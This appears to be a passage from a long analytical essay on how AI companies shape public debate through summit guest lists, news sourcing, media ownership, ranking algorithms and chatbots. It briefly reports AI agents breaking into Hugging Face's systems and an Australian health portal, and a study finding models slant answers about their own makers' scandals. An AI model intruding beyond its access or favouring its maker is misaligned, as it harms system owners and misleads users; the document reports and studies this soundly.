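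Cobb concludes only that the absences raise questions about how representative the meeting was. Some were voluntary, so a person's absence does not show that the organisers excluded them. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had concluded that he had "little talent" for questions of science and society and "no taste at all" for them.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first international AI summit, the AI Safety Summit held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, also had a narrow agenda, dealing mainly with the dangers of the most advanced models. The British government's published guest list was fairly balanced, with about 40 organisations from industry and slightly more from universities and civil society. But more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised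 the communities and workers AI affects most. They wanted attention for problems such as algorithms that dismiss employees. The government replied that its guests included academics and civil society as well as companies, but this did not address the complaint about what the summit would discuss.

Nadesalingam points out in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that the later summits in South Korea, France and India all dropped "Safety" from their titles, and argues that they came to resemble trade fairs.

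The titles exaggerate the change, at least at first. In Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government. Companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, their most specific promises of the summit series. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Government, governments recognise the developers' "particular responsibility" and "note" the commitments, which is a good deal weaker than requiring them.

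Before France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that world leaders, company heads and campaigners would attend. The closing statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* reproduces, focused on inclusive and sustainable AI, but it also included the claim that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" and praise for the two earlier summits. One prominent complaint about the weak treatment of safety came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who called the summit a missed opportunity. His complaint fits poorly with the theory that industry as a whole pushed safety off the agenda, although a company that markets itself as careful may also gain from making it.

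About 100 countries took part, and 58 of them signed the French text, along with the EU and the African Union, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The United States and Britain refused. The Journal's *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on 'ethical' AI* reports that Britain cited its national interest, while the American vice-president JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

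A year later in New Delhi, the United States did sign, though it had not changed its position. The head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reported that India had delayed publishing the statement by a day to collect as many signatures as possible. In a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the proposer needs only a majority, but a host who wants everyone's signature has to satisfy the most reluctant government. A text acceptable to a government opposed to global governance probably commits nobody to much. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, criticised the outcome.

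India's programme had seven parts, including human capital, inclusion, innovation and economic growth. Nadesalingam, who as an associate professor has a stake in the matter, says that about 150 academics attended but that "many hundreds" of people from industry outnumbered them and had more prominent platforms. These figures do not show companies' share of all participants. The prime minister, Narendra Modi, held a roundtable for chief executives but no equivalent for universities. The roundtable is more telling than the attendance figures because it gave executives direct access to Modi.

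Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027. Nadesalingam wants academics to use it to put risk, ethics and governance back at the top of the agenda. They would need the Swiss government to agree, because a government, not a company, chose the title and the guests for each of these meetings. Companies may have influenced those choices, but governments also had their own reasons for preferring growth to safety, such as attracting investment.

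### Counting the speakers in Dublin

On 14 October 2026 Ireland held an International AI Summit, outside that series, as part of its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The official website, the Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit* (2026), gave the theme as "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". The programme would also cover trustworthy governance, but "as a competitiveness advantage". A speaker who supported a safeguard even if it made European companies less competitive would have been arguing against the event's theme.

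The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission is a state body with a formal role under the EU's AI Act. In April, six months before the summit, it asked the Department of Enterprise to include experts on rights among the speakers and offered to suggest names (IHREC's *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026)). The commission's director wrote again in June. Malone (2026) said in *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* that no reply had come and that the published programme information showed no consideration of fundamental rights. As far as the letters show, the request went unanswered rather than being refused, which is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by a non-decision.

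The unions had more success when they complained in public. In July, the Financial Services Union (2026) objected that government, industry and researchers were going to discuss the future of work with nobody speaking for employees. In September, the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) told its members in a circular, *GSG 26-26 Workers’ AI Counter Summit* (2026), that the summit still had no worker representatives. Carolan (2026) reports in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* that Irish lawmakers then challenged the minister at a committee hearing, and that the organisers added one speaker from the CWU.

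Shortly before the summit, Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, published a count of the speaking slots on the official agenda:

| Who held the slot | Slots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business groups | 37 | 82% |
| The Taoiseach (prime minister) and other Irish ministers | 4 | 9% |
| European Commissioners | 3 | 7% |
| Trade unions | 1 | 2% |
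| Academics | 0 | 0% |
| Other civil society | 0 | 0% |

The result of such a count depends on the unit chosen, how the speakers are grouped and who is included in the total. If the seven politicians are left out, because they were the hosts or the people everyone else hoped to persuade, business held 37 of the remaining 38 slots, or 97%. Counting minutes instead of slots would make the union's share smaller in most plausible programmes. The union had to share a ten-minute slot with Technology Ireland, an employers' group. An equal split would give it five minutes, or 1.4% of a programme with six hours of talks.

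The sorting matters most for interpreting the 82%, because "business" here does not mean AI developers. The official website's list of speakers included the heads of Ryanair, an airline, and Kerry Group, a food company, which are more likely to buy AI than to sell it. Buyers and sellers want opposite things on some questions. An airline, for example, might well want the maker of a faulty chatbot to pay for its mistakes. But their interests are much closer on what employers may do with AI at work, which was the subject the unions wanted to be heard on.

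Carolan has campaigned for corporate accountability, but the official website independently supports her result. In September it listed 27 politicians and speakers, of whom 22 (81%) were company executives. That share is almost the same as Carolan's figure for the later agenda.

Single panels can be more lopsided than the overall speaker list. The one on AI in health had speakers from the drug companies Johnson & Johnson, Novartis and Sanofi, and from Nuritas, an Irish firm that uses AI to discover peptides. No health authority or patient group took part. These companies know a lot about discovering drugs, but the panel's title also included "Patient Care", a subject on which patients could have contributed their own experience.

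The count does not cover the audience. About 1,500 people were expected, and the organisers did not publish the guest list. The summit was a much more important forum if several hundred of them were officials working on AI rules than if most were sales staff. The timing suggests that the officials mattered, because Ireland was then chairing negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to European digital law that critics call deregulation. At least three European Commissioners were also due to attend.

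It also doesn't show what the speakers discussed, since an executive may raise a risk or a union official may praise a product. The discussion also depends on the moderator's questions. Mairead McGuinness, a former European Commissioner, chaired a discussion with leaders of Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson and asked them what kind of regulation Europe should pursue. A patient or a trade unionist might have answered differently, but the organisers had not put one on the panel.

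A count of speaking slots also leaves out conversations in the corridors, the exhibition floor, where companies showed robots and smart glasses, and events elsewhere in the city. The Centre for Digital Ethics held a "public-interest conversation" alongside the summit. A few days earlier, the CWU's technology branch had hosted a Workers' AI Counter Summit, with groups such as Oxfam and ARTICLE 19, under the slogan "Workers Against Slopaganda" (DATA Ireland's *AI Counter Summit* (2026)). A count of every AI event in Dublin that week would show a more balanced debate. But the counter-summit had a critical purpose and probably few company speakers, so each side mostly talked to its own audience, and only the main summit had the commissioners on its programme.

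### Why a government would fill a stage with companies

The Irish state convened the Dublin summit and paid at least €341,000 towards it. Two other state agencies also contributed, but the government did not disclose how much. On the available evidence, no company controlled the programme. However, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said it was working "in lockstep with the European Commission and our industry partners", which suggests cooperation but does not show who made the final decisions.

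The Irish government has an obvious reason to please technology companies. Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40% of the country's corporation tax in the previous year. A minister who left critics off a programme to avoid annoying these companies would be acting on an anticipated reaction, as in Gary, without any company having to ask. But a simpler explanation may be enough, which is that the summit was the kind of trade fair countries often hold, where nobody expects critics to get equal time. Several people at the summit told Carolan they saw it mostly as a national branding exercise, and the minister for AI had described it as "a premier platform to showcase Ireland's ambition" (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2026).

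The Irish government presented the summit as more than a trade fair. The Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit 2026*, another official page, promised "strategic dialogue" and listed academics among those it would bring together. That day the government also launched a Dublin Declaration, described as a shared vision for AI across Europe. A reader could reasonably assume that those sharing the vision included someone outside business and government.

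*AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, urged the critics to focus on the positives and announced a new forum on AI's effects in the workplace. Workers may get more than five minutes to speak there. But giving a difficult subject its own forum can also keep it out of the main one, much as Plott and Merlob's experimenters kept a popular option from a final vote by sending it to the wrong subcommittee. One way to check would be to see whether the forum's conclusions reach the ministers who negotiate EU law.

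### Two lunches

Smaller meetings can matter more than summits with 1,500 guests. The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, had a working lunch with AI executives on 17 June 2026, the last day of their summit in France. The Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), published that morning, listed the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the heads of six smaller firms among those due to attend.

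The host, France, seems to have considered balance. The smaller firms came from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain, so every G7 country had at least one company of its own present. This balanced the interests of countries that wanted an AI industry and addressed a real European worry about depending on American suppliers, but it did nothing for people with other interests in the technology. The theme, "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", listed safety first but included rapid deployment as a goal, so anyone who wanted slower deployment would have had to begin by disputing the theme.

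About 20 executives and investors attended the White House lunch of 29 September 2026, including the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Google, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). The lunch produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that the attendees signed and that they and President Trump described as "morally binding". It encourages companies to put internal controls on model training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other people's systems, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said would be each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty.

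OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems, and one had entered the portal of Australia's public health service. If invited, a representative of either victim could have asked why the auditor's findings should go only to the directors of the company responsible. The guest list made that question less likely, although nobody outside the room knows whether an official raised it.

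The government also had leverage over the companies. Austin recalls in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) that Trump had earlier threatened them with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, attended the signing and revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. The Accord appears to approve regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards together, something they had said competition law made difficult. But Austin notes that the administration can still threaten to enforce that law if it dislikes the outcome, particularly if the companies agree to slow down.

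So the lunch is better evidence that a few executives and officials settled a public question in private than that the executives dictated the answer. Austin's complaint covers both groups, since the public was absent and had no vote on what they agreed. This case skips the link in the earlier chain of proof that concerns the public's beliefs, because a closed meeting led directly to a policy. It is unclear whether a different guest list would have produced a different policy.

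### Changing an invited speaker's talk

An invitation to speak does not guarantee speakers control over what they say. In July 2025 Abeba Birhane, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin and a prominent critic of the AI industry, gave a keynote at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, organises the summit, which the Paris statement had named as a place where governments would follow up on their commitments.

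Birhane wrote afterwards that, only hours before the talk, the organisers had asked her to remove references to Palestine and Israel from her slides, along with a slide that accused Meta of illegally downloading data to train its AI. She gave an edited version. The organisers told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views on the role of technology in society, and did not deny asking for the cuts.

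Birhane published the details of the request under her own name, and the organisers had every reason to correct her account if it was wrong. It is much less clear who wanted the changes. A UN agency has to get along with its member states, which could explain the requested changes about Palestine and Israel without any company being involved. The slide about Meta is more relevant to industry control, but the organisers may simply have feared a legal complaint, and no evidence has emerged that Meta asked for anything.

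Anyone using the Dublin method at AI for Good would have correctly recorded Birhane's keynote as a slot for an independent academic, but would not have noticed the missing slides. The audience would not have noticed either if Birhane had kept quiet, as a less established speaker hoping for another invitation might have done.

### The case for having companies in the room

Organisers still have good reason to invite companies, because only the developers could make the commitments at Seoul or describe the controls they use in training. *Tech at the Table*, an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation (2026), argues for their presence while taking the risks seriously. It notes that companies already take part in international discussions of AI, but objects that nobody has properly defined who participates, why, what happens to their contributions, and what they have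 to answer for afterwards.

It proposes settling these questions before companies get access. Participants would have defined roles, outsiders would be able to check what companies report, and accountability would be built into the meetings. The aim is to learn from the companies without letting their wealth determine their influence. For the White House lunch, this would probably have meant asking the executives to explain their safety controls and then giving the audit reports to someone other than their own boards.

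The Center also surveyed 32 private-sector participants. Their most common answer was that stronger mandatory accountability would improve results for both their organisations and the public, though fewer than half may have chosen it. The Center says that the sample does not represent the private sector as a whole, and even a random sample of 32 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that 37 business speakers would all have argued against regulation. A convener who wanted to know what companies think of binding rules could ask them directly, and also invite someone able to recognise an evasive answer.

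## Whose voices the news carries

Few people attend summits or read conference proceedings. Most learn about a technology's risks from the news, where reporters and editors choose which subjects to cover and whom to quote. A company can often influence those choices without asking, because it has things reporters need.

### Why reporters turn to companies

Reporters need news, and a company provides it every time it launches a product. Its press office then makes the story easy to write. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 Reuters Institute study of AI coverage, one British technology journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did so regularly. Several at tabloids and online outlets had traffic targets and tight deadlines, which made it risky to spend an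 afternoon finding a new source who might not give a usable quote.

Some journalists also admitted to reusing quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles. This spreads the first reporter's choice of whom to quote to other outlets. Someone who reads the same researcher's opinion in four newspapers may not realise that only one reporter interviewed the researcher.

Companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology. The Reuters Institute counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned the 150 most-cited academic AI researchers in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16% of researchers with ties to industry received 18% of the academic citations but 65% of the news mentions.

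Using a statistical model, the institute estimated that in Britain researchers with industry ties received about 35 times as many mentions as those without, and in the United States about 21 times as many. It warned that these estimates were very uncertain, and the simple averages show smaller differences of about 8 and 11 times. A few famous people account for much of the difference. Twelve of the 300 researchers received 64% of all mentions, and nine of those twelve had strong industry ties. Companies may also have hired some of them because they were already famous, in which case the news coverage came before the industry tie.

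The effect of access on coverage is harder to study. An outlet that relies on interviews with chief executives has a reason not to annoy them, even if nobody at the company has made a threat. Birhane and colleagues argue that journalists have to help spread the industry's narratives "or face exclusion". This is plausible, but it is hard to say how often it happens because a refused interview usually leaves no trace in the published article.

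This affects which questions an article covers, as well as the answers. A story about a product launch will usually cover what the product does, how it compares with its rivals and who might buy it. A press office is unlikely to suggest a story about whether the company should have launched the product at all.

The same thing can happen when the story begins with a critic. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) describes a New York Times article about X's failed lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had studied antisemitic posts on the platform. The article quoted the center's chief executive on its right to do research, then moved on to Elon Musk's other lawsuits. It did not discuss how researchers were losing access to data on several platforms, although the case was an obvious occasion to do so.

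### Counting the sources

The first large count of sources, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (December 2018), covered eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry was the largest group of individual sources, though at 33% it was well short of a majority. Universities provided 17%. Editors also had their own priorities, with right-leaning outlets emphasising economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones emphasising ethics and discrimination.

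In 2023 Tanner and Bryden studied about 1,000 articles. According to Birhane and colleagues, the study found that journalists quoted corporate sources by far the most often, and that none of the 25 people and organisations they quoted most came from civil society. A list of the top 25 tends to favour industry, though, because a few companies dominate AI while civil society consists of many small groups. If reporters quoted 200 charities twice each, the charities would have 400 quotations in total, but possibly none would make the list.

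Barakat studied a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked for technology companies. Her full report, *Selective Perspectives*, puts civil society's share at 6%. Among all the people the articles mentioned, quoted or not, the shares were 61% and 3.5%. The Times also gave industry people more authority by tending to call them "AI experts", while it called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

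Much of the gap between industry's 33% share in 2018 and its 67% share in 2024 could come from differences between the studies. Brennen and Nielsen counted sources in six British outlets, while Barakat counted people in one American newspaper, so the figures don't establish that industry's share doubled. A count that classifies people with company ties as academics will also understate the industry's role, as happens with counts of research papers.

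It is also unclear what the right share would be. A newspaper that reports on a company's product or lawsuit ought to quote the company. Giving every side equal space would not solve the problem either, because balanced reporting can slow an audience's progress towards the truth, as it did in Weatherall and colleagues' model. The low figure for civil society is most worrying if coverage should reflect the concerns of the people a technology affects, since charities, unions and rights groups often collect those concerns.

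Many people in the industry complain that reporters are obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen compares this complaint with the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that coverage was mostly positive about AI and treated it as an economic subject. Researchers in Canada similarly found few critical voices and a tendency to cover AI as business news. People remember alarming stories, but these do not seem to have been typical in the years the studies cover.

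### After AI risk became a political story

Coverage began to change when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles from the twelve months around the launch and found that media attention rose tenfold in the six months after the release. Articles increasingly centred on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger.

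Barakat's count came about a year later and still found twice as many people from technology companies as from everywhere else put together, at least in one newspaper. Some of the "experts" in the earlier articles may also have worked for AI companies, so those articles may not show that companies were losing influence over the coverage.

Much less is known about what has happened since March 2024, because research on news sources appears slowly. In a 2025 study, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker examined who gets a say in Swiss, German, British and American coverage, but only up to November 2022. Birhane and colleagues examined 75 Reuters articles published between October 2023 and March 2025. They found signs of industry capture in 64 of them, with more per article around the Paris summit than around the earlier summits. However, they looked for tactics such as lobbying or playing down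 risks, and did not count whom Reuters quoted. They also selected articles partly by company names and words like "CEO" in the title, which made company behaviour more likely to feature.

The claim that industry voices dominate the news rests on counts made before AI risk became a leading political story. That dominance may have weakened as legislators, unions and campaigners found more to say, or persisted because reporters still need access and expertise. A new count should not be expensive, since AI models could extract the quotes. Researchers writing in the Columbia Journalism Review tested seven models on this task, using New York Times and Associated Press articles, and found that they did surprisingly well.

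Even an up-to-date count would only show where the speakers work. Company employees sometimes warn of danger. The Axios report of November 2026 on employees' fears about unreleased models relied on people willing to describe what was happening inside OpenAI and Anthropic. A count like Barakat's would probably have recorded that article as dominated by industry, even though it was very damaging to both companies.

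Worried insiders can still influence which risks the public hears about. People who train models are more likely to fear losing control of one than to fear a landlord using it to reject tenants. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work Nielsen discusses, complains that journalism about extinction diverts attention from present problems such as discrimination and the technology's use of energy and water. Whether this distorts the debate depends on how likely and how serious each danger is, and we can't determine that by counting sources.

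### Owners, customers and donors

A company that owns a news outlet need not depend on reporters' goodwill. OpenAI's purchase of TBPN is the clearest example in AI. OpenAI said the agreement explicitly protected the show's control over its guests and programming, and Fortune (2026) reports that the founders also say the deal contains such a clause. Axios quotes John Coogan, one of the hosts, as saying that the show is live, so "we don't need to run anything through anyone".

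In the same announcement, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote that she also wanted to use the team's talent for communications and marketing outside the show. OpenAI had no chief communications officer at the time. The hosts, who decide how hard to press a guest about OpenAI, may therefore also help promote its products, and a clause about guests and programming does not remove that conflict. The parties did not disclose the full terms, so outsiders can't tell what would happen if OpenAI broke its promise.

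Judging by the price, OpenAI seems to have wanted something other than a profitable talk show. Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI paid in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for the show. Even $100 million would be 20 times the show's 2025 advertising revenue, and OpenAI was giving up that revenue. The Next Web (2026) reports about 70,000 viewers for an average episode, so $100 million would be roughly $1,400 per viewer.

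But TBPN already took AI money before the sale. Its sponsors included the Google division that makes the Gemini models, so the alternative to OpenAI's ownership was a show that sold advertising to OpenAI's competitor. OpenAI still owned TBPN in November 2026. There is still a fear that the hosts will now go easier on OpenAI. Sam Altman tried to calm it by saying he did not expect them to.

Much larger outlets belong to individuals with a stake in AI. *Media Capture*, a March 2026 report by the campaign group MediaJustice, lists several. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post. Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle is involved in building AI data centres, financed the merger that brought CBS News under his son's control. An owner's stake in AI is not in itself evidence that the owner has interfered with coverage of it.

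Far more outlets have AI companies as customers. In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles, for instance to train models. MediaJustice reports that nearly every major American publisher now has at least one such deal, and puts the value of News Corp's agreement with OpenAI at $250 million. CNN joined a Google programme in October 2026. According to Katz (2026), in *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?*, more than 400 publications worldwide take part, including Axios and the Financial Times. Katz points out that the money does not necessarily give publishers more control over how readers find their journalism.

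Some newsrooms also receive gifts. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, with $25 million in cash distributed to newsrooms over the last few years. That is a tenth of the reported value of the News Corp deal, but a modest grant can matter more to a small non-profit newsroom than a large contract does to News Corp. Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica and has consulted for two organisations that pass on OpenAI's money. He urges caution about the funding but does not think newsrooms should refuse corporate gifts, because a newsroom that banned certain donors would face doubts about whether it could cover them fairly and would seem to endorse all the others.

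Technology companies' payments to newsrooms are well documented, but their effect on coverage is mostly feared rather than shown. MediaJustice expects newsrooms that depend on this money to investigate the companies less. It compares them with the newspapers of the 1960s, which it says were slow to report the dangers of smoking because cigarette companies were their biggest advertisers.

The comparison is a reasonable warning, but commercial ties can bias coverage against a company as well as for it. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and later licensed its articles to Amazon, so it has a financial reason to be hard on one and gentle with the other. Axios was already in Google's programme when it published its report on employees' fears, which suggests that such payments do not prevent damaging stories about the industry. A better test would be whether a publisher's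 coverage of a company softens after that company starts paying it, while its coverage of other companies stays the same.

### Does coverage change what people discuss?

A news outlet's sources and owners matter less if its coverage has little effect on its audience. Media agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important, rather than on what they think about those issues. In their classic 1972 study of it, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ranked the issues of the 1968 presidential campaign much as the news had emphasised them. But editors also try to cover what their readers already care about, so a match like this cannot show whether the coverage shaped voters' priorities or reflected them.

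King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading news outlets to publish at randomly chosen times. The negotiations took nearly five years, and 48 mostly small American outlets helped, 33 of them in the main experiments.

For each experiment, the researchers chose one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration, jobs or climate. Between two and five outlets volunteered to cover it together and agreed on a narrower subject that would not go out of date. The researchers then found two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and picked one at random. The outlets published their articles in that week, usually on the Tuesday, and published as normal in the other. Any consistent difference in the number of Twitter posts about the policy area between the two weeks would be an effect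 of the articles.

The researchers ran this experiment 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, each time adding about three articles to the news. Posts about the whole policy area rose by 19% on the first day, and the effect faded to almost nothing by the sixth. In total, each set of articles produced about 13,000 extra posts, or more than 4,000 per article.

The study's best-known figure, a 62.7% increase, compares the extra posts from the whole week with the number on a single ordinary day. Compared with a whole week's posts, the increase was about 10%, which is still a lot for three articles in small publications.

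The increase came at least partly from more people joining in. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the articles. The articles may have changed people's minds, or they may have prompted people who already agreed with them to speak up.

Larger outlets may have larger effects. King and colleagues looked informally at a New York Times story about fracking and drinking water, and saw discussion of water quality rise by more than 300% for a day. But they had searched for surprising stories on quiet news days, so that figure is probably not typical. Small outlets also have some advantages. MediaShift (2017) names Yes! magazine and Making Contact among the participants, and reports their trade association's view that such publications have loyal readers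 who are eager to share their stories on social media.

Technology was not among the eleven policy areas. The experiments also mostly took place in quiet weeks, whereas AI is now in the news constantly, so three more articles might go unnoticed. More fundamentally, the researchers varied whether articles on a subject appeared, not whom those articles quoted. Their result supports the idea that someone who can get a subject into the news can get people talking about it, but it does not show how the conversation changes when two-thirds of the people quoted work in the industry. Testing that would require publishing versions of the same article with different sources and assigning readers to them at random.

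Getting people to talk about an issue is also easier than changing what they want done about it. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, on four experiments with about 15,000 participants in total. They compared the effects of true and false news on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Whether the news was true or false strongly affected people's factual beliefs, but had almost no effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

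The researchers made the same comparison for sponsored content, which advertisers pay to place on a news site and editors usually do not check. Its effect on factual knowledge was only modestly smaller than the effect of the site's own journalism. A company that wants the public to learn a convenient fact may therefore be able to buy space on a news site instead of owning the outlet or winning over its reporters.

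## How feeds, search and chatbots rank what people see

A news story can get people talking only if it reaches them, and on social media and in search engines, a ranking system largely determines whether it does. The system scores each available item and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top, where most people stop looking.

Suppose a feed has four posts about AI and room for three on the first screen. The system gives each post an engagement score, for how likely the user is to react to it, and a source score, for how reliable its publisher has been, then combines the two.

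| Post | Engagement | Source | Total with 50% weight on engagement | Total with 55% weight on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital chatbot recommended wrong doses | 40 | 84 | 62.0 (first) | 59.8 (fourth) |
| A company launches a new chatbot | 70 | 52 | 61.0 (second) | 61.9 (first) |
| Video of a dancing robot | 80 | 38 | 59.0 (third) | 61.1 (second) |
| Two chief executives quarrel | 90 | 24 | 57.0 (fourth) | 60.3 (third) |

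Moving five percentage points of weight from source to engagement drops the hospital story, the only post about a risk, from the top of the feed to below the first screen. An engineer might make this change to keep people on the app longer, without thinking about hospitals.

Ranking gives less control over the agenda than a committee chair has when leaving an option off the ballot, because anyone can scroll down or search for the missing story. But it is harder to notice, because each user sees a different feed rather than the single agenda a committee shares.

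### Search results

Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* that biased search rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. Their five randomised experiments involved 4,556 people in the United States and India, according to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later study in the same series.

Epstein and Li (2024) applied the method to the question of whether AI is useful or dangerous in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* They recruited 378 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about AI and gave them up to 15 minutes with an imitation of Google. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to AI first, another saw the most hostile first, and a control group saw them in a mixed order.

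Of the 246 people in the two groups with biased rankings, 124 chose the favoured side before searching and 155 did so afterwards. Epstein and Li report this as a 25% increase, which sounds larger than it is because it is measured against the original 124. The favoured side's share of the groups rose from about 50% to 63%, a net gain of one person in eight.

The same arithmetic applies to Epstein's more famous claim to the press, quoted by Zweig in *Watching the watchers*, that "as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups" can be shifted. If 50 of 100 undecided voters favour a candidate at first, an 80% increase brings the total to 90. That is a shift of 40 voters rather than 80, though it would still be an enormous effect.

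Hostile pages had a stronger effect than favourable ones in the AI experiment. After allowing for a small drift in the control group, putting hostile pages first moved people about 1.3 points against AI on an 11-point scale, while putting favourable pages first, as a search company might do to improve AI's reputation, moved them about 0.65 points towards it. The second effect was perhaps weaker because people already leaned slightly towards AI.

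These experiments probably exaggerate what a search engine could do today. The rankings were extreme, Epstein and Li measured opinions immediately afterwards, and they collected the data in March 2016, when it was easier to find people with no firm view of AI. Much of the evidence also comes from one team. But real users search more than once, and in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, the favoured candidate's gain grew from 14.3% after one biased search to 22.6% after three. Noticing the bias may not help, since the few people who spotted it in a 2015 experiment shifted further than the rest.

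### Feeds

Experiments on real feeds have found smaller effects, and often none. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the usual ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) found that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

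Related experiments had the same result. Showing Facebook users less content from like-minded sources did not make them less polarised (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Removing reshared posts did not change attitudes either (recounted in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*).

An experiment on X suggests why switching an algorithm off might do so little. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could also test the effect of switching the algorithm on.

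People who switched the algorithm on became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Across all policy and current-events questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Their party allegiance and their dislike of the other party did not change. People who switched the algorithm off did not change their political views.

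Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this difference. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. Those users would keep seeing the activists' posts after switching back to the chronological feed. If so, a test that only switches the algorithm off would miss the effect the algorithm had already had. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from everyone else, for instance in how much they like to control what they see.

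X's algorithm made posts from news organisations 58% less likely to appear and posts from political activists 27% more likely to appear. A newspaper's choice of whom to quote about AI has less influence on people who rarely see the newspaper in their feeds.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds. This changed how people felt about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues had detected no such effect from X's own algorithm in their experiment, but a null result for one ranking does not mean that no ranking could have an effect.

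### Chatbots and their makers

A search engine shows the user ten links to choose from, while a chatbot usually gives one answer, and the user can't see what it left out. This matters most when the user asks about the company that built the chatbot.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded requests. Other AI models graded how favourable the answers were without being told which model had written them. Finke and Casper then compared how each company's models treated its own scandals with how they treated its rivals' scandals, adjusting for how bad each scandal was.

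| Company | Partiality towards itself (0 = none, 1 = the most possible) |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

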